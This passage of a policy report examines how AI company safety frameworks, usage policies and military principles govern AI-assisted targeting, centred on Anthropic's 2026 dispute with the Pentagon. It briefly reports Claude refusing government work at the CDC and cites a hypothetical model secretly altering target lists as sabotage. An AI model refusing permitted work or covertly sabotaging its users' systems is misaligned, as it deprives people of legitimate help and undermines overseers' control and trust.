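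Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems is closer to the setting of Maven. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects such systems to appear first inside AI companies and perhaps later "within government and other high-stakes settings". Some Central Command staff reportedly trusted Maven too much, so heavy reliance had already begun. But the threshold concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model that secretly altered target lists to provoke a nuclear war would be a clear example, but one that repeated an outdated database entry would not.

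Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigns one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to review major contracts for consistency with the policy. A defense contract would presumably go through this review, but the policy has no threshold for targeting that the officer could apply. Anthropic leaves harms outside the scaling policy to other measures, including the Usage Policy that its customers must follow, and says it wants the scaling policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important.

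### Twelve policies compared

Other companies made similar choices. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the published policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and listed the threats that each one covers. Sorting its entries into broader groups gives these totals:

| Threat | Policies that cover it, out of 12 |
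|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks, including malware | 11 |
| Automated AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or high autonomy | 5 |
| Manipulation | 2 |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 |
| Choosing military targets | 0 |

METR made this comparison in December 2025. Anthropic's current thresholds leave out cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, which METR had listed for an earlier version. Google has combined misalignment with AI research, and neither company has added military targeting.

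Companies are free to cover more than the usual threats in their frameworks. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, considers it critical to develop measures for biological design tools, which are often specialized models trained on biological data. It thus aims to extend its frontier framework to narrow software. Nvidia's risk categories depend on a model's intended use and degree of autonomy. A company that applied this approach to targeting would have to ask whether its software only marks a truck on a screen or steers a drone into it. Nvidia's list of potential risks doesn't include targeting, though Russia's V2U drone carries a small Nvidia computer.

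### The argument that CBRN weapons hide targeting

Khlaaf and colleagues offer an explanation for lists like METR's. They argue that fear of CBRN weapons led policymakers to two remedies: reporting rules for models trained with a great deal of computing power, and limits on publishing model weights. Limits on weights are meant to keep dangerous models away from outsiders, but they don't restrict an army that already has a model and uses it for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). Khlaaf and colleagues consider this the more urgent problem because such systems are already in use and civilians' lives depend on them.

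Much of their argument is about personal data. Commercial foundation models learn partly from information about identifiable people, which developers scrape from the web or buy from data brokers. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that data collected to target advertisements can also help a state track individuals and put them on a target list, and that no reliable method removes it from a trained model. An enemy could also corrupt the models' public training data. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to address personal data in training sets and to make military developers document where their data and labor come from. They also suggest that military AI may need to be entirely separate from commercial models.

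Their complaint about scope is well supported, since none of the twelve policies covers targeting. President Biden's 2023 executive order lends further support. It set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the threshold for other models. Policymakers were evidently willing to write a special rule for specialized models in biology, but they did not write one for targeting. Even a threshold that low would be about 30,000 times the training compute of the small truck detector described earlier.

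There is less evidence that attention to CBRN weapons caused the neglect of targeting. Khlaaf and colleagues identify no targeting rule that anyone abandoned because of it, and most people who test for biological risks would not otherwise have tested military detectors. But if AI laws build on the companies' own commitments, as Shoker and Dorsey argue, the companies' omission of targeting may have made it easier for legislators to omit it too.

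It was easier in 2024 to call the CBRN danger hypothetical. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, and Anthropic now has classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Deaths from such weapons made with AI are still hypothetical, but people have already died in strikes that armed forces planned with AI. A company can reasonably prepare for the first harm, but that doesn't justify ignoring the second.

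The proposed remedies suit some targeting systems better than others. Keeping personal data out of commercial models might make it harder to use them the way Israel reportedly used Lavender. It would not affect a detector trained on pictures of tanks, and it would not have corrected the DIA's record of the Minab school. Documenting where data comes from is more promising if armed forces do it for target records as well as training sets, because a reviewer could then see when someone last confirmed what a building was.

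### The case for the frameworks

The companies have good reasons for leaving target detectors out of their frameworks. The frameworks, like compute thresholds, are meant to catch unexpected abilities in general models, and a detector with one known job has no such abilities.

OpenAI sets its threshold at thousands of deaths so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size. If releasing a model without safeguards added a 1-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic that killed 10 million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths, almost five times the 2,080 in the detector example. Nobody knows the real probability, and the comparison depends heavily on it. At 1 in 100,000, the expected toll would be 100 deaths, fewer than at Minab. Still, a company that can prevent even a small chance of a pandemic should probably do so, and a framework that covered every serious harm might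 give the worst ones too little attention.

A company can also act only on what it makes. Anthropic could not have tested the V2U's detector, which Russian engineers reportedly trained from a model that anyone can download. An AI company would be poorly placed to judge the detector anyway, because armies hold the evidence that matters, which is how it performs on the battlefield.

This defense is much weaker for language models in targeting systems. Anthropic built Claude and supplied it for national security work, and its employees know far more than any officer about how Claude fails. Shoker and Dorsey want the whole targeting system tested, which a company could not do alone because it lacks the classified data and does not control the procedures. But it could measure how often its model describes a protected building as military, or omits the date of the record it is summarizing. None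 of the three frameworks requires such a test, though their focus on mass-casualty weapons does not prevent a company from adding one.

The companies publish thresholds before a model reaches them and describe what they will do when it does. Armed forces could borrow this practice by deciding, before they field a detector, what false alarm rate would make them withdraw it. Astra shows that such a commitment can affect a developer's conduct even when the developer interprets its own rule generously.

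### The four questions

The frameworks don't usefully apply to a narrow perception system. Google's definition of a frontier model requires "significant generality". Google may check whether a less advanced model needs a full assessment, but that assessment would look for the same few dangerous abilities. OpenAI's framework covers smaller models distilled from larger ones if their abilities increase unexpectedly, but a system that detects trucks would not reach any of OpenAI's or Anthropic's thresholds.

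The companies require measurements of dangerous capabilities rather than of accuracy in identifying targets. OpenAI wants evaluations with high precision and high recall, meaning that they should correctly show whether a model has reached a dangerous level, but it doesn't set a minimum for how accurately a model identifies a building or a vehicle. The companies' measurements also leave much to judgment. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research required more subjective assessments than it would like.

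The developers do most of the checking of their own models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires an outside review of a report in only two cases: when the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review. A yearly outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but does not judge the results. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the company's board can reverse their decisions. OpenAI uses outside testers when they are available and it sees a need. Google leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function" within the company. None of these arrangements includes anyone who represents the people in the places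 where a military customer will use the model.

A framework can delay or restrict the release of a company's own model, as Astra showed. Anthropic commits to a delay only when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model or when all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. OpenAI and Google may accept weaker safeguards if a competitor has already released a similar model with fewer protections, though OpenAI promises to remain more protective than that competitor. For target detectors, this reasoning would permit almost any release, because good detectors are already free to download. Once an army has a model, the frameworks give the company no say over individual strikes, so any limit on them has to come from the terms on which the company supplies the model.

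## Company limits on weapons use and Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon

AI companies restrict military use of their models through usage policies and contracts, which are separate from their safety frameworks. A usage policy sets out what the company forbids all customers to do, and a contract can loosen or tighten those rules for a single customer, such as an army. Safety frameworks cover what a model is able to do rather than what people may do with it, so a company could forbid customers to choose targets with its model even if its framework never mentions targeting.

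### Usage policies and Google's dropped pledge

Anthropic's policy in April 2026 barred customers from using Claude to make "systems designed to cause harm to or loss of human life", according to *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), a record kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. A new version with further provisions on weapons development took effect on November 12. ConductAtlas notes that the new version does not exclude any industry outright, so an arms manufacturer could still use Claude for permitted work. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has also let the company agree on different restrictions with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

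OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). Read literally, this would bar an ordinary customer from using ChatGPT to choose a target. The Pentagon has a separate contract with OpenAI that sets different terms.

Google's general terms are looser. The December 2024 version of its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bars content that facilitates terrorism but has no clause on weapons. The clause closest to targeting bans some automated decisions that harm individual rights and are made without human supervision, with examples such as employment and health care.

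Google once had a much broader rule. After employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, it published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that day that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but names no application it will refuse.

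Google's old pledge applied to any technology, so it would have covered a drone seeker with a few million parameters as well as a frontier model. It would have been harder to apply to Maven's detectors, because Google could have argued that a detector informs an analyst and does not "directly" facilitate injury. Still, the pledge could have kept Google out of some narrow military software, which limits on the use of a language model cannot do.

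### From the Pentagon's demand to the ban on Claude

Anthropic's terms for Claude were looser for military customers than for the public. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, has used a version called Claude Gov since March 2025, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. By January 2026, Claude Gov's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

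In the fall of 2025, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. Officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI services contracts.

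Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He also warned that he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the bans.

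Amodei refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other Claude as essential. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The bombing of Iran began the following morning, while Claude was still part of the Maven Smart System.

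The formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4 and went less far than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026) explained in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter affected contractors only where they used Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon work. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". He had signed the memo that justified the designation and described Anthropic as a hostile party on March 2. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

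### The reasons each side gave

Amodei defended the two bans on different grounds. His argument for banning mass domestic surveillance was mainly that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and powerful AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

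His case against fully autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. He wrote that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that the guardrails such weapons need do not exist yet. He did not object to the weapons in principle, and thought they might prove critical to national defense. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

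The Pentagon objected mostly to a private company having a say in whether a lawful use could go ahead. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's bans on these uses would have prevented little that the department planned to do.

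Michael said, for example, that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage restrictions. But the worry is still reasonable, because a commander facing a missile attack has no time to ask a supplier whether a defensive system counts as "lethal autonomous warfare". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful uses.

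A contract could remove much of that uncertainty by defining the banned uses and stating which defensive systems are exempt. The "all lawful uses" clause has the opposite weakness for a supplier. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons, so if a company relies on that policy, the limit lasts only until the department changes it.

### The agreements other companies made

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It described three red lines, under which the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, and that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

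The published contract wording was weaker than the red line on weapons. It allowed all lawful purposes and barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the limit could shrink if the Pentagon changed its policy. As further safeguards, OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety software, and not on devices such as drones. That would help keep the models out of a drone's guidance system, but a model in the cloud could still rank targets.

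In a leaked internal message, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He later apologized for its tone and called the assessment out of date. Later in the year, OpenAI repeated its three restrictions and said its principles for national security work applied to its existing Pentagon contract.

Google and Elon Musk's company xAI were also Pentagon suppliers. In July 2025 the department gave each of them, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil when it opened that December. If the department has followed Hegseth's January order, any newer contract with Google or xAI also permits any lawful use.

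### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, it challenged the designation the Pentagon had made under a law that defines the risk as the danger that an adversary might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. In Washington, it challenged the decision the Pentagon had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

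In California, Judge Lin blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority and that the government had denied the company a fair process. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but by the summer it argued instead that the company might supply a poisoned update. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

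In April, the D.C. Circuit in Washington refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with how the military obtained AI during a war. On September 25, the court upheld the Pentagon's decision two to one.

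*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's reasons for the ruling. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way. The majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

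The rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, but the judges interpreted some of the same events differently. In one case, Claude refused government work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the disputed operation. The Washington majority gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgment of the risks, writing that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

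On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree, because it had overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided yet, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in force.

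### What the limit would have covered

Suppose the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms on February 27. Very little of the targeting described so far would have changed.

| Use | Would the limit on fully autonomous weapons apply? |
|---|---|
| A Maven detector marks a truck and an analyst accepts the mark | No, because other developers made the detector |
| A drone's own detector picks a vehicle and the drone attacks it | No, unless Claude were part of the drone's software |
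| Claude ranks 1,000 targets and officers approve them | No, because people make the decisions |
| Claude summarizes an outdated file on a school and an officer approves the strike | No, for the same reason |
| Claude labels the pictures used to train a drone's detector | Unclear, because Claude would help to build the weapon's software without running it |
| Claude chooses a target and launches a weapon by itself | Yes |

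The limit depends on whether a person takes part, however briefly. Amodei defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that picks and attacks its targets with no person involved. A system in which an officer approved a target every five seconds, or 720 an hour, would fall outside that definition. It is less clear whether the limit would apply if an officer approved in advance an attack on every vehicle of a certain type in a certain area.

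The restrictions would also have been hard to enforce. Judge Lin described them as a "purely contractual limit", since Anthropic could neither block a forbidden use nor see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores. A company in that position can learn of a breach only by being told or by asking. When an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned Claude's use in an operation, Michael cited the question as one reason to distrust the company.

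OpenAI may be better placed to notice a breach, since it runs its own safety software in the cloud. But software designed to detect forbidden uses would not be meant to flag a request to rank targets if the contract allows it.

### Is the limit set too low?

In August 2026, Shoker and Dorsey argued that company red lines set "a remarkably low bar". A company can look responsible for refusing to build an extreme weapon while its models help military staff find, rank and check targets every day. A narrow ban may make that everyday use look safer, because people may assume that anything the company allows has passed a test.

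Shoker and Dorsey argue that the companies mostly test their models in controlled, static settings, so they learn little about how the models affect an officer who is tired, rushed and under orders. The companies rarely measure whether such an officer relies too heavily on the model, fixes on its first suggestion or gradually loses the skill to judge without it. Shoker and Dorsey also argue that developers train many language models to keep users engaged, which may encourage people to defer to the models.

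According to Judge Lin's order, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test a new Claude model before it goes into use. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The order doesn't specify whether they include targeting, and no results are public, so the tests address only part of the complaint.

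The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps commanders reduce civilian harm, shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025, according to the Pentagon annual report cited by Shoker and Dorsey. The report also credits the center with a layer of civilian information for the Maven Smart System and with an AI assistant that cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in an Army exercise. That would be useful if the results were as accurate as before, but the time saved does not show whether the faster checks caught as many schools.

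They want states to prove, before using a system, that it allows people to follow the law of war, and they want companies to supply the information needed. Critics now have to find evidence of harm afterward. In the case of Minab, that has meant waiting for a report that the Pentagon has not released.

Anthropic can reasonably reply that its terms, like its safety framework, can apply only to its own products, and that it limited use in autonomous weapons because it believed its model was not reliable enough. A company that knows its product may fail at a task is right to refuse to sell it for that task, even if it can't fix every other danger in a war.

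Neither reply fully covers targeting support, because Claude was part of Maven and the reliability argument also applies to ranking targets. If Claude makes too many mistakes to choose a target alone, its suggestions are safe only if reviewers catch enough of those mistakes. Amodei's statement gave no error rate for either task and did not estimate how many errors a reviewer would catch. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target may add little to the model's reliability.

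Anthropic could answer that officers can do useful work with an imperfect model, as they do with imperfect detectors, and that it isn't the company's place to run their reviews. It would also have struggled to demand more. It had asked for only two narrow bans, and by its own estimate, the government's full measures threatened to cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The Pentagon would probably have rejected a ban on ranking targets even faster.

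The Pentagon might have found it easier to accept a contract term requiring measurement, because it would not have given Anthropic a veto. For example, the Pentagon could have agreed to test how often Claude describes a protected building as military, and to share the rate without revealing the targets. Anthropic would then have had a figure to support its argument about reliability, and the Pentagon would have known where its officers most needed to check Claude's work.

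### The four questions

Companies' current limits apply to a narrow perception system only if one of their models is part of it or helps to make it. The public usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI bar ordinary customers from using their models to develop a drone seeker, but anyone could build one with other tools. Google's old pledge was broader, but it applied only to Google.

None of these terms requires a measured level of performance. Anthropic gave poor reliability as a reason for its ban, but the contract does not specify how reliable Claude would have to become before Anthropic lifted the ban.

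The Pentagon does most of the checking itself. It tests the models and knows how its officers use them, while Anthropic sees neither the prompts nor the risk scores. OpenAI keeps more control over its models, but it also has a contract to protect. Courts can interpret the terms if the parties sue, but the Anthropic cases have mostly been about the government's retaliation and powers, not any particular strike.

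A company can keep its own model from an army by refusing to sell it, which gives it more control over targeting than its safety framework does. But Anthropic can't recall a model already running on the Pentagon's systems, and its refusal did not stop the department from reaching an agreement with OpenAI the next day. Anthropic's contract did not apply to detectors or seekers from other suppliers, so any minimum standard for those would have to come from the military's own rules.

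## Military AI principles in the United States, NATO and the United Nations

Since 2020 the Pentagon, NATO and several groups of governments have adopted principles for military AI. These principles cover all AI, including a drone's detector and general models such as Claude, whereas company rules apply only to a company's own models and most AI laws apply only to very general ones. The principles all call for testing, and most call for reliability, but none sets a maximum acceptable error rate.

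### What the principles require

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had proposed them in part to protect America's lead, according to its *DIB AI Principles supporting document*. The principles apply to both combat and non-combat uses, as Digital Watch's *US Department of Defense adopts principles for ethical AI* notes, and they don't single out any type of model.

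AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the full wording of the reliability principle. Each AI capability must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. Whether a capability needs new tests in a new place depends on how narrowly staff define its use. If they define it as finding people in drone video over Afghanistan, a Maven detector needs new tests before it goes to the Philippines. If they leave out the place, the old tests still count, although Maven did much worse in the Philippines.

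The principle of traceability requires staff to understand how an AI system works and what data sources it uses, according to the Department of Defense's *A Closer Look*. Four years after the Pentagon adopted this principle, Central Command had "no way of knowing" whether AI had contributed to the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

NATO adopted six similar principles in its AI strategy of October 2021. Its reliability principle closely follows the Pentagon's and adds that testing may include national or international certification. In 2023 a NATO review board began writing a certification standard for responsible AI, and the alliance's revised strategy of July 2024 called for a testing network across its members. Neither strategy's published summary specifies a minimum score for detectors. In 2025 NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System.

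The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and its description of AI includes the ability to recognize patterns, so it would apply to Maven's detectors, the software that ranks their output and the seeker on a drone. Governments that endorse it promise to test systems rigorously within well-defined uses and to make sure that systems which keep learning in service don't lose their safety features. The declaration is not legally binding, and no outside body checks whether governments keep these promises.

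### How "reliable" could become a test

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, comes closest to a usable definition of reliability: "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Staff could turn this into a test by writing down the requirement and the conditions, which the memorandum does not specify.

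For example, an army might require a launcher detector to find at least 90% of launchers in snow and to mark no more than 1% of other vehicles as launchers, with 95% confidence in each result.

- If a detector finds only 90% of launchers, it has less than a 5% chance of finding 29 out of 29. A perfect score on 29 launchers would therefore be enough. If the detector missed one, the test would need 46 launchers.
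- If a detector wrongly marks 1% of other vehicles, it has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 of them without a false alarm. A clean run on 299 vehicles would be enough.

These tests are small. In the earlier example of 100 launchers among 100,000 vehicles, a false-alarm rate of 1% made eleven of every twelve alarms wrong. Reaching 90% precision in that search would require a rate of about 0.01%. To demonstrate that rate, the detector would have to produce no false alarms on about 30,000 vehicles in snow, and on another 30,000 each in desert and forest. Many frames of the same truck would count only once. Most of the cost would be in collecting and labeling the pictures.

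### Guidance for language models and for detectors

The Pentagon has written separate guidance for generative AI. In 2024 its Chief Digital and AI Office hired the data company Scale AI to design tests for military language models. That December the office published a toolkit that mostly helps teams planning to use generative AI identify and manage risks such as invented facts. The toolkit doesn't set a maximum rate of invented facts for a model that summarizes target files.

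The same office has funded the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a collection of free software mainly for testing image classifiers and object detectors. One tool alters test images to imitate a higher altitude, a different camera or haze, so testers can see how far a detector's score falls. Another warns testers if new images differ too much from the training set. With some pictures of the Philippines, testers could have used tools like these to anticipate Maven's trouble there.

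The vision software is the more exact of the two because it produces figures such as precision and recall. But it is a set of tools and imposes no rule, so a detector with poor results can still be used.

In December 2024 the Pentagon's operational test office issued a manual for testing all kinds of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In April 2025 the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University published a guidebook by Mellinger, Brooks and colleagues on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons. Judging by its subject, the guidebook probably does not cover a detector that reports to an analyst.

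Testing methods are better for detectors than for language models. Shoker and Dorsey write that the Pentagon has used machine vision in targeting since 2021, while language models arrived later and spread much faster than anyone's ability to test them for real-world risks. The complaint that safety work neglects narrow vision models is fair for the AI companies' frameworks but not for the Pentagon's test tools. The Pentagon could measure its detectors well, but it hasn't published the results or any minimum score.

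### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth changed the department's priorities on January 9, 2026, with the memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). It was one of three memoranda that set what *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, calls a "wartime-speed" agenda. Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

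He ordered the department to arrange with AI companies for their latest models to reach troops within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with contracting and hiring rules. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department is to judge its AI projects by deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, and to base future funding mainly on the last two.

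Hegseth ordered one benchmark for the models' answers, covering "objectivity", by which he meant the absence of ideological tuning. There is no equivalent benchmark for how often a model mistakes a school for a barracks. A "mission impact" measure could include such errors if someone chose to count them.

The strategy does not mention computer vision. Its seven leading projects include GenAI.mil, which is meant to put leading commercial models in the hands of three million personnel, and Agent Network, which applies AI agents to decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another project, Swarm Forge, tries out new ways of fighting with AI, which could easily involve drones with detectors. The strategy pushes for frontier models to be used quickly rather than scrutinized more closely.

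The strategy neither repeals nor mentions the five principles of 2020. Under the heading of "responsible AI", Hegseth called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and ordered the department to bring all its existing AI guidance into line. The Pentagon's original announcement, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, is now in a historical collection on its website, with a warning that some information may be out of date. Archiving the page doesn't by itself show that the principles have lapsed.

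Militaries have reasonable grounds for deploying new models quickly, since an old model may make mistakes that a newer one would avoid, and field use can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. But they learn little from field use unless investigators examine the software behind a mistaken strike, and American investigators have not done so.

Thirty days is also enough for some serious tests. To show with 95% confidence that officers using a new model wrongly approve fewer than 1% of bad targets, testers would have to give them 299 bad targets and see them reject every one. If one target in ten were bad, the officers would have to judge 2,990 targets. At two minutes each, this would take about 100 hours, or ten hours for each of ten officers. Writing 2,990 realistic target files with known answers would take far longer, but the department could prepare them in advance and reuse them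 with different officers when the next model arrived.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026, replacing the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets this as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The memorandum calls on the military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available "without delay" and gives them 120 days to speed up their purchasing.

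The memorandum gives testing more weight than Hegseth's strategy did. The agencies must test all the AI they adopt, detectors as well as language models, and it must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Robustness means keeping up "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including conditions a system wasn't designed for, such as the snow that caused problems for Maven's detectors. The memorandum doesn't set the level of performance required.

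The presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until early October to submit standard testing methods for national security AI. None appear to be public, and the memorandum allows classified versions. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it, and an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

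One clause addresses the kind of dispute the Pentagon had with Anthropic. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's approval. This protects a unit from losing its software during a battle. It also means that a company that discovered a dangerous fault in its model could warn the Pentagon but could not withdraw the model without approval.

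### Staff and money

Before it sped up adoption, the Pentagon cut the offices that would do much of this checking. In May 2025, five months after the operational test office issued its manual on AI, Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46. Congress created the office to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon argued that the cut removed duplicated work and would save more than $300 million a year.

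The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 people to nine in the same year. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the Pentagon's report to Congress also records cuts and terminations among staff who work on civilian harm elsewhere in the department. Testing targeting requires people like these, who know which buildings are schools, as well as software testers. During the war with Iran, Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers, who advise commanders on whether strikes are lawful.

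No published budget appears to show what the Pentagon spends on testing AI, let alone detectors, so staff figures are the best evidence available. If the test office had finished its cuts by the start of 2026, the two offices together had about 55 people, down from about 134 a year earlier. The department wanted new models faster while it had fewer people at the center to find their faults. We can't tell from these figures whether testing got worse, since the armed services have their own testers.

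### Summits on responsible military AI

For years, international talks about military AI were mostly about autonomous weapons. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, writes that since 2023 governments have paid increasing attention to other military uses, partly through summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first was held in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action". The blueprint concerned military AI in general, including decision support, so it was well suited to systems like Maven.

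Support has since fallen. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in February 2026, signed its declaration, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. Ukraine, Britain, France and Germany signed, but the United States and China did not. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* suggests that the summits could take over some of the training and assistance "previously done" under the American-led Political Declaration. That wording implies that this work has stopped or shrunk.

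The United States backed a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The 2025 resolution authorized three days of discussion and a written summary. The American delegation said it risked leading to global governance of military AI.

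### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN's most detailed work concerns autonomous weapons and takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

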